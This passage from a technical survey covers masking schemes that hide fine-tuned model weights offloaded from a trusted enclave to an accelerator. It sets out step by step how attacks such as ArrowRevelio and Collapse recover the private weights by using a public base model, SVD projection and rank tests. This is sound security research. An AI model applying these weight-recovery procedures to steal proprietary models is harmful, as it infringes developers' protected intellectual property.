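Even so, a column that fine-tuning has changed a lot gives the attacker just as much information once he has matched it to the public model. He uses the public model to find the column's position and estimate its length, but he copies its direction, including the private knowledge it holds, from the exposed weights. Heavy fine-tuning makes the length estimate less accurate, but he can correct it with labelled examples.

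## Sparse and low-rank masks

Adding a matrix R to the weights changes the direction of their columns, which scaling and reordering cannot do. The TEE must then subtract the effect of R from every result, so designers pick an R that is quick to multiply by. R can be sparse, meaning almost all its entries are zero, or low-rank, meaning it is the product of two thin matrices.

### Changing a few weights

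With a sparse mask S, the accelerator holds W + S and returns XW + XS, and the TEE subtracts XS. Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the TEE adds 6 to the last entry. The accelerator then holds (1, 2) and (3, 10), and for the input (1, 1) it returns (4, 12). The TEE multiplies the added 6 by the second input, 1, and subtracts the result from the second output to get (4, 6).

The TEE does one multiplication per changed entry for each token. Zhou and colleagues report that Magnitude, a scheme from 2021, changes about 1% of the entries. In a BERT-sized matrix that is about 5,900 entries, so the TEE does about 4.5 million multiplications for a 768-token text, 1% of the layer's total.

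Far fewer changes can make a network fail completely if they are well chosen. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) changed 275 of the more than 11 million weights in the image network ResNet-18, which reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the same as guessing among the ten classes.

NNSplitter finds these weights with a reinforcement-learning program. The program proposes filters in each layer, an optimiser changes weights inside them to make the network's errors as large as possible, and the program earns a higher reward the further accuracy falls. Three rules limit the changes:

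- NNSplitter alters only weights that lie within a small distance ε of a chosen number c. The TEE can then store c once, along with the positions, and use c in place of all the original values. This saves memory at the price of a tiny error in each restored weight.
- The new values stay within the network's original range, so that an attacker can't find them by looking for unusually large numbers.
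- The changes are spread over many layers, which makes it harder to repair the network by retraining one of them.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues report that the masked network resisted both fine-tuning and attempts to clip large values. They assume an attacker with little training data and no public base model to compare with.

A public base model makes the masked weights easy to find. Wang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned column was typically about 2 degrees from its public counterpart, which means that fine-tuning changed a typical weight by about 3.5% of its size. If the mask shifts a weight by the full size of a typical weight, that shift is nearly 30 times larger than the change from fine-tuning. The attacker subtracts the public matrix, finds the few entries with large differences, and replaces them with the public values. Each replacement is then wrong only by the small amount that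 fine-tuning changed the weight. The other weights are exact because the accelerator holds them unmasked.

A sparse mask also does little to hide a column's direction. Changing 1% of the entries in a BERT-sized column alters about eight weights. If the new values are of ordinary size, the column turns by about 8 degrees, while the closest wrong match in Wang and colleagues' tests was typically 78 degrees away. Adding ten times the typical weight to each of the eight entries would turn the column by about 45 degrees, but an attacker could then spot those entries without a public model.

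### Adding a low-rank matrix

A low-rank mask changes every weight. The accelerator holds W + ABᵀ, where A and B are secret matrices with 768 rows and r columns each. The TEE computes XABᵀ with two small multiplications and subtracts it from the accelerator's output.

LoRO, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, uses this kind of mask. They present it as a way to cover all the parameters, in response to the statistical weakness they found in earlier schemes. They report an average latency of 1.49 times, against 112 times for inference inside the TEE, with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. The TEE also replaces the mask from time to time.

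A low-rank mask ABᵀ is weak because it shifts the weights in only a few directions. Every column of ABᵀ is a linear combination of the r columns of A, so the mask can shift each column of weights only along an r-dimensional subspace. If the axes are rotated so that the first r span this subspace, the mask changes only the first r coordinates of each column. With a rank-2 mask on columns of 768 weights, the other 766 coordinates are unmasked.

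The attacker doesn't know A, so he has to find these r directions before he can ignore them. This should be easy against LoRO if he has the public base model. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, LoRO adds the mask without scaling or reordering anything, so subtracting the public matrix leaves ABᵀ plus the small changes from fine-tuning. A standard decomposition will then find the r directions in which this remainder is largest.

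### ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to stop ArrowMatch, their own attack on scaling and reordering. Zhou and colleagues broke seven schemes down into basic operations, and only ArrowCloak combines several of them. It scales the columns, adds a rank-1 mask and reorders the result.

Write w₁, …, wₙ for the columns of W. The TEE, or the developer's own server, prepares the masked matrix as follows:

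1. Draw a secret number kⱼ for each column and add up the columns in those proportions: v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ.
2. Draw two more secret numbers for each column, pᵢ and qᵢ, and compute w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.
3. Put the masked columns in a secret order and send them to the accelerator.

All the columns share the same vector v, which is what makes unmasking cheap. The accelerator returns Xw̄ᵢ = pᵢXwᵢ + qᵢXv for each column. The TEE computes the single product Xv, restores the order, and gets

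Xwᵢ = (Xw̄ᵢ − qᵢXv) / pᵢ.

Computing Xv takes about 590,000 multiplications for a BERT-sized layer and a 768-token text. Each output then needs one multiplication, one subtraction and one division.

For example, a weight matrix may have the columns (2, 1, 3), (−1, 1, 2) and (0, −3, 1). The TEE draws the coefficients k = (1, 2, 1), which combine the columns into v = (0, 0, 8). These numbers were chosen so that v lies along one axis. The TEE then scales the columns by p = (3, 2, 5) and adds q = (4, 1, 2) times v, which gives the masked columns (6, 3, 41), (−2, 2, 12) and (0, −15, 21). For the input X = (1, 1, 1), the accelerator returns 50, 12 and 6 in some order, and the TEE computes Xv = 8. It then recovers the true outputs, (50 − 32)/3 = 6, (12 − 8)/2 = 2 and (6 − 16)/5 = −2.

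In Wang and colleagues' tests, the mask raised the cosine distance between columns and their public counterparts from 0.0006 to about 0.90, compared with almost exactly 1 for random pairs. Surrogates built with ArrowMatch averaged 60.00% accuracy, or 1.10 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.65 times for the best earlier scheme in each test. Protection varied between tasks. The surrogate still reached 1.33 times the baseline on SST-2 with BERT-Base, but did worse than the baseline on three of the 12 pairings. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the average was 1.01 times the baseline.

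ArrowCloak was also fairly fast. With ArrowCloak on the SGX desktop, ViT-Base took 324 milliseconds per input, about 1.4 times as long as with Slalom but less than half as long as in the enclave. Unmasking took about 41% of ArrowCloak's time and GPU computation took 16%.

### The claim to rest on Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering weights masked by ArrowCloak amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and use as the basis for many encryption systems.

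In LWE, there is a secret list of whole numbers s and a modulus u. The attacker gets many samples, each made of a list a, drawn uniformly at random, and the number

b = a · s + e (mod u),

where e is a small random error. He has to find s. With u = 97 and the secret (3, 5), the list (50, 20) gives 250, which leaves 56. With an error of 1, the attacker sees 57. If there were no errors, he could solve for s by ordinary elimination, using as many samples as there are unknowns. Elimination adds and multiplies the equations, though, and with hundreds of unknowns the small errors grow until they swamp the answer.

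The problem's hardness depends on the modulus as much as on the errors. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Bootle and others that, without the modulus, the problem can be solved efficiently under mild conditions using least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to noisy data.

To connect this with ArrowCloak, Wang and colleagues combined the scaling, masking and reordering into one secret matrix H̃, so that the masked weights are W_obf = WH̃. If W_pre is the public matrix, then

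W_pre = W_obf H̃⁻¹ + (W_pre − W).

This looks like LWE written with matrices. The public weights correspond to b, the masked weights to a, the inverse of H̃ to the secret, and the fine-tuning changes to the errors. Wang and colleagues multiplied all four matrices by a power of two and rounded them to whole numbers. They checked that the fine-tuning changes looked normally distributed and had a standard deviation above 2√768, or about 55, as their version of LWE requires.

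### Three faults in the argument

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published an audit of this argument, which they found wrong in three ways.

The reduction runs in the wrong direction. A proof that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE must turn an arbitrary LWE problem into an ArrowCloak matrix, so that any program that breaks ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak in the notation of LWE, which shows only that a good enough LWE solver would break ArrowCloak. Easy problems can also be written in the form of hard ones. For example, the travelling salesman problem is hard in general but easy with three stops. Liu and colleagues consider the reversed reduction enough by itself to invalidate the hardness claim.

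The rounding breaks the equation. For example, 0.5 = 0.25 × 2, but multiplying each number by 256 gives 128 on the left and 64 × 512 = 32,768 on the right, which is 256 times too large. The same happens to the matrices, and taking remainders doesn't fix it. Slalom's arithmetic has the same extra factor, which it removes by dividing again before the next layer. The published mapping for ArrowCloak has no such step and doesn't account for the rounding errors.

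The matrices also lack the distribution that LWE requires. In LWE, a is uniformly random and the errors are drawn independently of it. In ArrowCloak, both the masked weights and the fine-tuning changes depend on the private weights, and scaling, masking and reordering give the secret structure. Testing whether the errors look normal does not detect these dependencies.

Many layers fail even that test. Liu and colleagues ran it on every protected layer of six fine-tuned models. All 73 layers passed in BERT-Base, 39 of 48 in GPT-2, 1 of 48 in a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and none of the 256 in two image generators. Every layer met the standard deviation requirement, but this isn't very informative, since multiplying by a larger power of two before rounding increases the standard deviation.

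The July 2026 paper on the masking scheme MOSAIC contains a separate criticism of the LWE argument. These faults remove the reason for thinking that ArrowCloak is hard to break, but they don't show that it's easy.

### Finding the shared direction

Liu and colleagues also built an attack, ArrowRevelio, which needs only the masked weights and the public base model. It works because ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same vector v to every column, and secretly reordering the columns doesn't remove this common direction.

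1. **Estimate the direction of v.** The attacker subtracts the average column from every column and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. He takes the top direction, û, as his estimate.
2. **Project it away.** He removes from every masked column, and from every public column, the part that points along û. What remains of a masked column is the remains of the private column, multiplied by pᵢ.
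3. **Match the columns.** He computes the cosine similarity of every masked column with every public column, and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.
4. **Fit the remaining numbers.** For each pair, he finds the scale p and the multiple b that make p × (public column) + b × û as close as possible to the masked column. He subtracts bû from the masked column and divides by p.

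The first step works because v is so long. It is the sum of several hundred columns, each multiplied by a number that the released code draws from 0 to 4. Liu and colleagues found that the columns typically neither cancel nor reinforce one another much, in which case v in a BERT-sized layer is about 68 times as long as a typical column, so the mask dominates the matrix. They prove that the error in û shrinks as the mask grows relative to the rest of the matrix. For the worst layer of BERT-Base, their upper bound on the error is about 1.8 degrees, and the measured error was under 0.03 degrees. Under their assumptions, the estimate also improves as the matrix gets wider, so larger models should be easier to attack.

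In the example with three columns, the shared direction is the third axis, so the attacker ignores the third number in every column. Suppose the public columns are (2.1, 0.9, 2.8), (−1.1, 1, 2.1) and (0.1, −3.1, 0.9). The first masked column, (6, 3, 41), becomes (6, 3). This has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with (2.1, 0.9), the first two numbers of the first public column, and a negative similarity with the other two columns. The other masked columns match their public columns just as clearly.

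The fit for this column gives p = 2.93 instead of the true 3, and the attacker reconstructs (2.05, 1.02, 2.8). The first two numbers are slightly too large but have exactly the private ratio of 2 to 1, while the public ratio was 2.33 to 1. The third should be 3, but 2.8 is the public value. In general, because b can take any value, the fit can't separate the mask from the private weights along the shared direction, so the attacker recovers only the public value there. With a rank-1 mask in a BERT-sized layer, the attacker loses the private information in one dimension out of 768.

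### Results against ArrowCloak

Liu and colleagues ran the attack on six models, using the random distributions from ArrowCloak's released code. Four of the models have a measure of accuracy. Three of these are classifiers, and the fourth marks polyps in medical images and is scored by how much the marked area overlaps the correct one.

| Model and task | Columns matched correctly | Victim's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
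|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, polyp images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack needed neither queries to the victim nor labelled examples. On BERT-Base, the whole attack took 11.5 seconds on a machine with one NVIDIA RTX 6000.

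The other two models were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, one fine-tuned with LoRA to draw jewellery and the other to draw emoji. The attack matched all of their columns. Given the same prompts and random seeds, the copied emoji model drew the same main subject as the victim but with different accessories, backgrounds and outlines. The evidence of a successful theft is weaker here because there is no score to compare and the images differ noticeably pixel by pixel.

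BERT-Base is the strongest case against the LWE argument. All its layers passed both tests on the error distribution, and the attack still recovered every column's position. Liu and colleagues also built an artificial victim by adding normally distributed noise to a public ViT, so its errors had the shape the argument requires. The attack matched 99.91% of the victim's columns.

Wang and colleagues correctly found that each masked column, taken alone, points in an almost random direction relative to its public counterpart. But they compared the columns one at a time, and the common vector is detectable only when all the columns are examined together. Liu and colleagues' paper includes no reply from Wang and colleagues.

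### Raising the rank

The obvious fix is to add more shared directions to the mask. If the mask has rank r, the attacker has to remove r dimensions and loses the private information in all of them. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base with SST-2. They also counted the arithmetic the TEE would need to correct the results, as a share of the arithmetic for running all 72 protected matrix multiplications itself.

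| Rank of the mask | TEE arithmetic, relative to no offloading | Columns matched correctly | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.05% |

An attacker who isn't told the mask's rank can find it by counting the singular values that come before a sharp drop. The drop follows the last mask direction and is at least a factor of 95 in every layer at rank 512, and larger at lower ranks. This method gave the right rank in all 72 layers at every setting.

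Matching stayed almost perfect because even a rank-512 mask leaves 256 dimensions unmasked, enough to tell 768 columns apart. The copy got worse as the rank rose because more of each reconstructed column came from the public model. At rank 512, the copy agreed with the victim on about half of the inputs, which is chance level because SST-2 has only two labels. But at that rank the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without an accelerator, leaving no reason to offload. At rank 128, the TEE does a quarter of that arithmetic, but the copy still agrees with the victim on 90% of inputs.

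These figures probably overstate how well higher-rank masks protect the model, because the attacker didn't train his copy. At rank 256 he has the correct order of all the columns and the private weights in two thirds of the dimensions. An attacker with a few hundred labelled sentences could fine-tune from there, but Liu and colleagues did not test how much that would improve his copy.

### When the attack fails

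ArrowRevelio depends on the mask standing out from the weights. If the columns cancelled and left v short, or if one direction of a higher-rank mask were much weaker than the others, the decomposition could return the wrong directions. Liu and colleagues found no severe cancellation in 100 random draws for each matrix.

Deliberately weakening the mask is unlikely to help. A 768 × 768 matrix of random numbers whose columns have length 1 has a largest singular value of about 2. A mask that adds a vector of length 1 to every column, always along the same line, has a singular value of √768, or about 28. So even a mask whose columns are the same length as those of the weights would stand out clearly, at least if the weights look random. Real weights have some strong directions of their own, which narrows the gap. A much weaker mask might escape detection, but it would barely change the columns'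 directions, so ArrowMatch would work again.

The matching step can also fail. It works only if the projected columns are long enough and different enough from one another to compare, and if the private columns have stayed close to the public ones. Heavy fine-tuning would weaken it for the same reasons it weakens ArrowMatch.

Most importantly, the attacker needs the right public model. Liu and colleagues tried the attack on GPT-2 using a model of the same shape that someone else had trained from scratch. The attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, about the same as guessing. The attacker can detect a wrong model, though. Liu and colleagues scored each candidate by how far a column's best match beat its second-best, and the correct GPT-2 scored 0.805, compared with 0.009 for the other model. An attacker with a list of plausible public models can therefore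 try each one.

If the developer trained the model from scratch, there is no right candidate to find. Wang and colleagues write that ArrowCloak remains effective in this case. But estimating the shared direction uses only the masked weights, so an attacker could still estimate it and project the mask away, leaving columns that are scaled, reordered and missing one dimension. ArrowCloak would then protect the weights little better than scaling and reordering alone, even though the TEE still has to compute Xv.

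## Changing the masks between inferences

A TEE can replace its secrets from time to time by drawing new random numbers, masking the same weights with them and sending the accelerator the new version. According to Zhou and colleagues, LoRO, SOTER and ArrowCloak use this kind of key refresh, while NNSplitter, Magnitude, TransLinkGuard and TSQP keep one mask permanently.

### Why designers refresh

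Refreshing the masks can stop an attacker who learns a secret gradually. Suppose the attacker needs recorded activations from 5,000 tokens to be sure of the column order. If the TEE picks a new order every 1,000 tokens, the attacker has to start again each time.

Changing the masks resembles changing the keys of an encrypted channel, except that the TEE applies each new mask to the same weights, whereas a channel uses each new key for new messages. An attacker therefore needs to unmask only one version of the weights, and can store every version and compare them.

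Activations don't have this problem, because they change with every input. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov, 2026) describes a system that hides activations by applying a new random mixing to each batch. An attacker sees each batch under only one mixing, so they never get two masked copies of the same numbers. The system adds about 20% to 30% to the running time of Llama-2 7B.

### What one refresh costs

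To change the masks, the TEE has to rewrite every entry of the matrix. For a BERT-sized layer under ArrowCloak, it computes the shared vector, scales the columns and adds the mask, which takes about 1.8 million multiplications. This is 0.4% of the 453 million that the accelerator needs to process a 768-token text. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, masking the weights of a BERT block took 67 of the 923 milliseconds. If the TEE changed the masks every 100 inferences, it would spend less than a millisecond per inference on masking each block.

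To change the masks, the TEE also needs access to the original weights and must send the whole masked model to the accelerator again. The matrices in BERT-Base's 12 blocks hold 85 million weights, or about 340 MB at four bytes each. For a language model with 7 billion two-byte weights, each change moves 14 GB. If the developer's server does the masking instead, as Wang and colleagues allow, the customer has to download the model again each time.

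### Every cheap combination has the same form

Designers could also try to strengthen a refreshed mask by chaining more operations together. Zhou and colleagues proved that this leads to nothing new. Any affordable combination of sparse masks, low-rank masks, column scaling and column reordering reduces to

W̃ = (W + S + L) D P,

where S is sparse, L has low rank, D scales the columns and P reorders them. The proof needs only a few rules:

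- Two scalings in a row make one scaling, and two reorderings make one reordering.
- The TEE can exchange a reordering and a scaling if it adjusts the scaling. For example, swapping columns a and b and then multiplying the first by 2 and the second by 5 gives (2b, 5a). Multiplying a by 5 and b by 2 and then swapping them gives the same result.
- Scaling or reordering a masked matrix acts on the weights and the mask separately, so (W + L)D = WD + LD. LD still has low rank, and SD is still sparse.
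- The sum of two low-rank masks has low rank, and the sum of two sparse masks is sparse.

Applying these rules to any chain gives WDP + L′ + S′. Setting L = L′(DP)⁻¹ and S = S′(DP)⁻¹ turns this into the form above.

ArrowCloak is the case where S is zero and L has rank 1. Chaining ten of these operations is equivalent to applying one of each, except that the rank and the number of changed entries may be larger, and both make unmasking slower. The theorem doesn't cover schemes that combine columns with one another, such as GroupCover, or that reorder both the rows and the columns of the same matrix.

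The common form also means that one attack can target several schemes. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, uses several masked versions of the same matrix, each with new L, D and P. It assumes S stays the same, because the two schemes with sparse masks, NNSplitter and Magnitude, never change them.

### Matching the columns of two versions

The attacker first works out which columns of two versions came from the same private column. Each version has a different low-rank mask, so he can't compare the columns' directions and instead uses the rank of a group of columns, the number of independent directions among them. For example, if one of three columns is the sum of the other two, the rank is at most 2.

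The matrix H = W + S is the same in every version. The attacker places k columns from version 1 beside k columns from version 2. Each of these 2k columns is a scaled column of H plus a contribution from a mask. If each mask has rank r, the two masks together add 2r directions.

If both selections use the same k columns of H, the rank is k + 2r. If s columns of the second selection are not in the first, the rank rises to k + s + 2r, up to a maximum of 2k. With k = 32 and r = 2, the rank is between 36 and 64.

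| Columns of H that both selections share | Rank of the 64 exposed columns |
|---|---|
| 32 | 36 |
| 31 | 37 |
| 20 | 48 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 4 or fewer | 64 |

Unrelated columns of 768 entries would almost certainly have rank 64, so a lower rank shows an overlap and gives its size. Scaling or reordering the columns does not change the rank. To allow for rounding error, the program counts only directions above a small threshold.

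The attacker turns this test into a full matching as follows:

1. He draws 32 columns at random from each version until the rank falls below 64. This happens in about one draw in 100. With 80 columns per side instead of 32, Zhou and colleagues calculate that about 94% of draws overlap enough.
2. He exchanges columns in the second selection one at a time and keeps each exchange that lowers the rank. At rank 36, both selections hold the same 32 columns of H, in unknown order.
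3. He removes one column from each side. If the two removed columns match, the rank falls to 35. Otherwise it stays at 36. Repeating this pairs up all 32 columns.
4. He adds one unmatched column to each side. The rank is 37 if the two match and 38 if they don't. He repeats this for the other 736 columns.

The last step takes at most about 271,000 tests for each pair of versions. Each test takes a few million multiplications, so the worst case takes about as much computation as running the layer a few thousand times. None of these steps uses the public base model.

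### Removing the low-rank masks

Two matched columns contain the same column of H, with different scales and masks. The attacker doesn't know the scales, so he can't cancel the shared column by subtracting one from the other. Instead, he compares the spaces that groups of columns span.

The attacker takes four columns of H and looks at both versions of each, eight exposed columns in total. These span eight dimensions, four from H and four from the two masks. Both versions of another four columns also span eight dimensions, including the same four from the masks. These two spaces intersect only in the mask directions, which isolates the masks. The attacker then repeats this with versions 3 and 4, whose masks point in different directions.

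The attacker now knows which directions each pair of versions leaves unmasked. The masks in versions 1 and 2 affect only four of the 768 dimensions, and those in versions 3 and 4 affect a different four, so he can use each pair to recover what the other hides.

As a smaller example, suppose a column of H is (2, 1, 3). Version 1 adds 8 to the third number and exposes (2, 1, 11). Version 3 adds 6 to the second number and then doubles the column, exposing (4, 14, 6). The attacker has already found that the mask added in version 1 affects only the third number and the one added in version 3 affects only the second. Neither added mask changes the first number, which is 2 in version 1 and 4 in version 3, so version 3 has twice the scale. The attacker reads 2 and 1 from version 1 and computes the third number from version 3 as 6 / 2 = 3, which recovers the column exactly.

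For the BERT-sized layer, the attacker solves the same kind of problem for each column, with 768 equations and nine unknowns. Eight unknowns describe the masks, and the ninth is the relative scale. This gives the attacker H in the order and scale of version 1.

### Recovering the order, the scale and the changed entries

The attacker now has the private weights, but they are reordered and scaled, and the sparse mask has changed a few of them. He then needs the public base model so that he can match each column to the public column with the closest direction, as in ArrowMatch, and fit its scale.

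He then compares every entry with its scaled public counterpart. The entries that differ most, relative to the usual differences in their row and column, are probably the ones the sparse mask changed, so he replaces them with the public values. Finally, he corrects the remaining errors in the column lengths and the replaced entries by fine-tuning the model on labelled examples that amount to less than 1% of the original training data.

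### Results

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ViT-Base, BERT-Base and two versions of Qwen2.5 with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The ten pairings of model and task were all classification, one on images and nine on text. They attacked five published schemes and the full combined form, with S fixed and everything else refreshed.

| Protection | Mask | Average surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
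| NNSplitter | fixed | 90.54% |
| TSQP | fixed | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | fixed | 90.59% |
| LoRO | refreshed | 90.63% |
| ArrowCloak | refreshed | 90.33% |
| Combined form (W + S + L)DP | refreshed, except S | 89.97% |
| Unmasked weights | – | 91.11% |
| Black-box baseline | – | 62.51% |

In all 60 combinations of scheme and pairing, the surrogate's accuracy was within three percentage points of the accuracy from unmasked weights, and in a few it was slightly higher. The largest gap was for ArrowCloak with the larger Qwen model on MNLI, at 88.48% compared with 91.41%. Schemes that refresh their masks resisted the attack no better than schemes with fixed masks. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of less than a point between schemes mean little.

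Zhou and colleagues also checked each step separately in three attacks on the combined form, using BERT-Base on MNLI. On average, the attack matched 100% of the columns between versions and 100% to their public counterparts. The recovered low-rank masks were 99.97% similar to the true ones. Of the entries that the attack flagged as changed by the sparse mask, 99.36% had been changed, and it found 99.22% of all changed entries. The high surrogate accuracy therefore comes mainly from recovering the weights, and fine-tuning has little left to correct.

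### Why more refreshes can help the attacker

Zhou and colleagues conclude that refreshing the masks more often can make the weights easier to steal. They base this on algebra and did not measure how surrogate accuracy changes with the number of refreshes. The effect is probably small for ArrowCloak as published, because ArrowRevelio already gets an accurate copy from one masked version. That attack loses the private information in one dimension out of 768, and further versions would recover it.

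Refreshing a mask exposes more when the mask has a higher rank. Liu and colleagues found that ArrowRevelio's copies get worse as the rank rises, because a single masked version then hides more of the private weights. A rank-256 mask hides a third of the 768 dimensions, but a refresh would hide a different third. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space normally share no direction, so the two versions together would expose every dimension.

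The attacker could find each version's mask separately with Liu and colleagues' method, match the columns to the public model, and combine the parts that each version exposes. Even a rank-512 mask would not be safe, because each version would expose 256 dimensions. Four versions would then give 1,024 measurements of each column, enough to solve for its 768 weights and the unknown scales. This combined attack is untested, but it suggests that a designer who uses a high-rank mask should not refresh it.

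### How many versions the attacker needs

Collapse uses four versions of the masked weights, which the attacker can collect by leaving the software running until the TEE has refreshed its masks three times. Refreshing the masks less often delays the attack but does not prevent it.

Three versions instead of four should also be enough to identify each mask separately, because the mask space of versions 1 and 2 and the mask space of versions 1 and 3 have only version 1's mask in common. With only two versions, the attacker could find the four dimensions that the masks occupy together but could not tell the masks apart. He would use the public model's values in those four dimensions and the private weights in the other 764.

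### Refreshing the sparse mask too

The published tests keep the sparse mask S fixed, so it cancels along with the weights when the attacker compares versions. If the TEE also refreshes S, the changed entries raise the rank and disturb the matching.

Zhou and colleagues describe a way around this but report no experiments with it. The attacker runs each rank test several times on small random subsets of the rows. Subsets that contain changed entries usually give a higher rank than those that don't, so the lowest rank that keeps appearing is the correct one. The attacker identifies the changed entries as the positions that repeatedly raise the rank, and leaves them out when removing the low-rank masks.

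This works only if clean subsets are common enough to find. Telling rank 63 from rank 64 takes at least a 64 × 64 submatrix, or 4,096 entries. NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of the weights, so about nine in ten such submatrices would be clean. Magnitude changes about 1%, so the chance of a clean submatrix would be about one in 10¹⁸. Against a mask like Magnitude's, the attacker could not start the matching from random columns.

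The attacker could still start from the public model by removing the low-rank mask from each version and comparing directions. Confirming a match would then take only ten rows of five columns from each version. These 100 entries would all be clean about 37% of the time.

Once an attacker has aligned the masked versions of the weights, a changing sparse mask protects the weights less than a fixed one. A fixed mask always covers the same entries, so the attacker has to fill them in from the public model. With a new mask each time, an entry covered in one version is usually visible in the next. If each mask changes 1% of the entries at random, only about 0.03% of entries are altered in two or more of three versions. For the rest, the attacker can take the value that at least two versions share.

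### Without a public base model

The attacker needs only the exposed versions to do the matching and remove the low-rank masks. Even if the developer trained the model from scratch, the attacker could still reduce the combined form to a scaled and reordered matrix with a few changed entries. The main remaining protection would then be the secret order, to the extent that the activations do not reveal it.

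Refreshing the order does not make it harder to find, because the attacker only needs the order of one version.

### What a refresh would have to change

Refreshing the mask is safe only if the new version shows the attacker nothing that earlier versions hid. The masks that take little compute do not meet this condition because each version leaves most of the weights' structure visible, and each new low-rank mask leaves a different part visible.

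A dense mask drawn uniformly modulo a prime would remain secure if changed between inferences. If the accelerator holds W + R₁ and later W + R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are independent, every possible W is equally consistent with what the attacker sees, however many versions he collects. But removing such a mask would take the TEE as much work as computing XW. Braverman and Newman's trapdoored matrices would also be safe to refresh if their hardness assumption holds, but they save little computation at BERT's size.

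Changing the weights themselves would not solve the problem either. If a developer retrained the model slightly before each refresh, the versions would no longer share an identical H, and the exact rank tests would become unreliable. But attacks like ArrowRevelio work on a single version, and the attacker needs only one good copy.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose mixing the columns and rows with one another, so that an exposed column no longer corresponds to a single private column.

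## Mixing weight vectors with one another

With a mixing mask, each column sent to the accelerator combines several private columns. The TEE keeps the coefficients and uses them to separate the results.

For example, let W have the columns (1, 3) and (2, 4). The TEE sends the first column plus twice the second, which is (5, 11), and three times the first plus the second, which is (5, 13). For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns 16 and 18. The TEE knows both combinations, so it can solve for the true outputs, (2 × 18 − 16)/5 = 4 and (3 × 16 − 18)/5 = 6.

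Unmixing a combination of all 768 columns in a BERT-sized layer would take the TEE as much work as running the layer. Designers therefore mix a few columns at a time or arrange the computation so that the TEE rarely has to unmix. With groups of eight columns, the TEE does eight multiplications per output, or 4.7 million for a 768-token text, which is 1% of the accelerator's work.

### GroupCover

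Zhang and colleagues proposed GroupCover in 2024, together with an attack on earlier masks. It masks the kernels of image networks by "mutual covering", in which the kernels in a group hide one another. ShadowNet was broken because the accelerator held the random filters alongside the kernels they masked. GroupCover avoids this weakness because, when kernels mask one another, the accelerator holds no separate noise to subtract.

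Zhang and colleagues report that GroupCover protects a model about as well as keeping all of it in the TEE, and more than three times as well as earlier schemes. They report 19% overhead over an unprotected model and negligible loss of accuracy. But *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) calls the overhead high, and *Amulet* lists GroupCover as having to use the TEE for every nonlinear layer and as unable to handle transformers.

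GroupCover's security claim comes from its designers' own experiments. The papers that introduced ArrowMatch, Collapse and ArrowRevelio covered attacks on other schemes, and Zhou and colleagues' list of seven published schemes omits GroupCover. Zheng and colleagues rate its security "Low" in a comparison table, but this is weak evidence of a break because the same paper credits GroupCover with the best balance of security and overhead among existing schemes.

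### What a public model reveals about a small group

Mixing columns changes their directions, but the mixed columns of a group still span the same space as the private columns. An attacker who has the public base model can exploit this shared span.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the public columns (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) into the private columns (1.1, 0.1, 1.9) and (0.1, 2.9, 1.2). The accelerator holds the sum of the private columns, (1.2, 3.0, 3.1), and twice the first minus the second, (2.1, −2.7, 2.6). Both private columns lie in the plane spanned by these two exposed columns. The attacker finds the point in that plane closest to the first public column. This point is about (1.13, 0.03, 1.92), which is 0.08 away from the first private column, while the public column is 0.17 away.

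The attack works much better with long columns. A group of eight columns with 768 entries spans only eight of 768 dimensions. The point in that space closest to the public column differs from the private column by the part of the fine-tuning change within those eight dimensions. If the change has a random direction, that part is about √(8/768), or 10%, of its size. The attacker would then recover about 90% of the private change in each column.

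The attacker must first find which exposed columns are mixtures of the same original columns. If the coefficients are of similar size, an exposed column has a cosine similarity of about 1/√8, or 0.35, with the public version of each of the eight columns mixed into it. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the closest wrong match for an unmixed column had an average similarity of only 0.20. The attacker would at first miss some original columns because their coefficients are too small, but exposed columns that share most of their originals clearly form a group.

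These figures are calculated, not measured, and GroupCover's additional masking may make the groups harder to find. Short kernels also help the defender, because a group of a given size hides more of the change. A group of eight would hide about 54% of it in a first layer with 27 weights per kernel, but only about 6% in a deeper layer with 256 input channels and 3 × 3 kernels, which has 2,304 weights per kernel.

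Larger groups hide more but give the TEE more work, as raising the rank of ArrowCloak's mask does. With groups of 192 columns in a BERT-sized layer, the TEE would do a quarter of the layer's work and hide about half of each column's private change.

### ConvShatter

Zheng and colleagues' own scheme, ConvShatter, also protects image networks. It splits each kernel into a part that is specific to the kernel and a part that the whole layer shares, so that the TEE can restore the shared part cheaply. The developer masks each layer as follows:

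1. Shuffle the input channels of the kernels in a secret order.
2. Create some extra kernels. A few are bases, which the mask uses, and the rest are decoys that serve only to confuse an attacker.
3. Draw one secret coefficient between 0 and 1 for each basis and add up the bases in those proportions.
4. Subtract this sum from every kernel in the layer.
5. Send the accelerator the altered kernels, the bases and the decoys.

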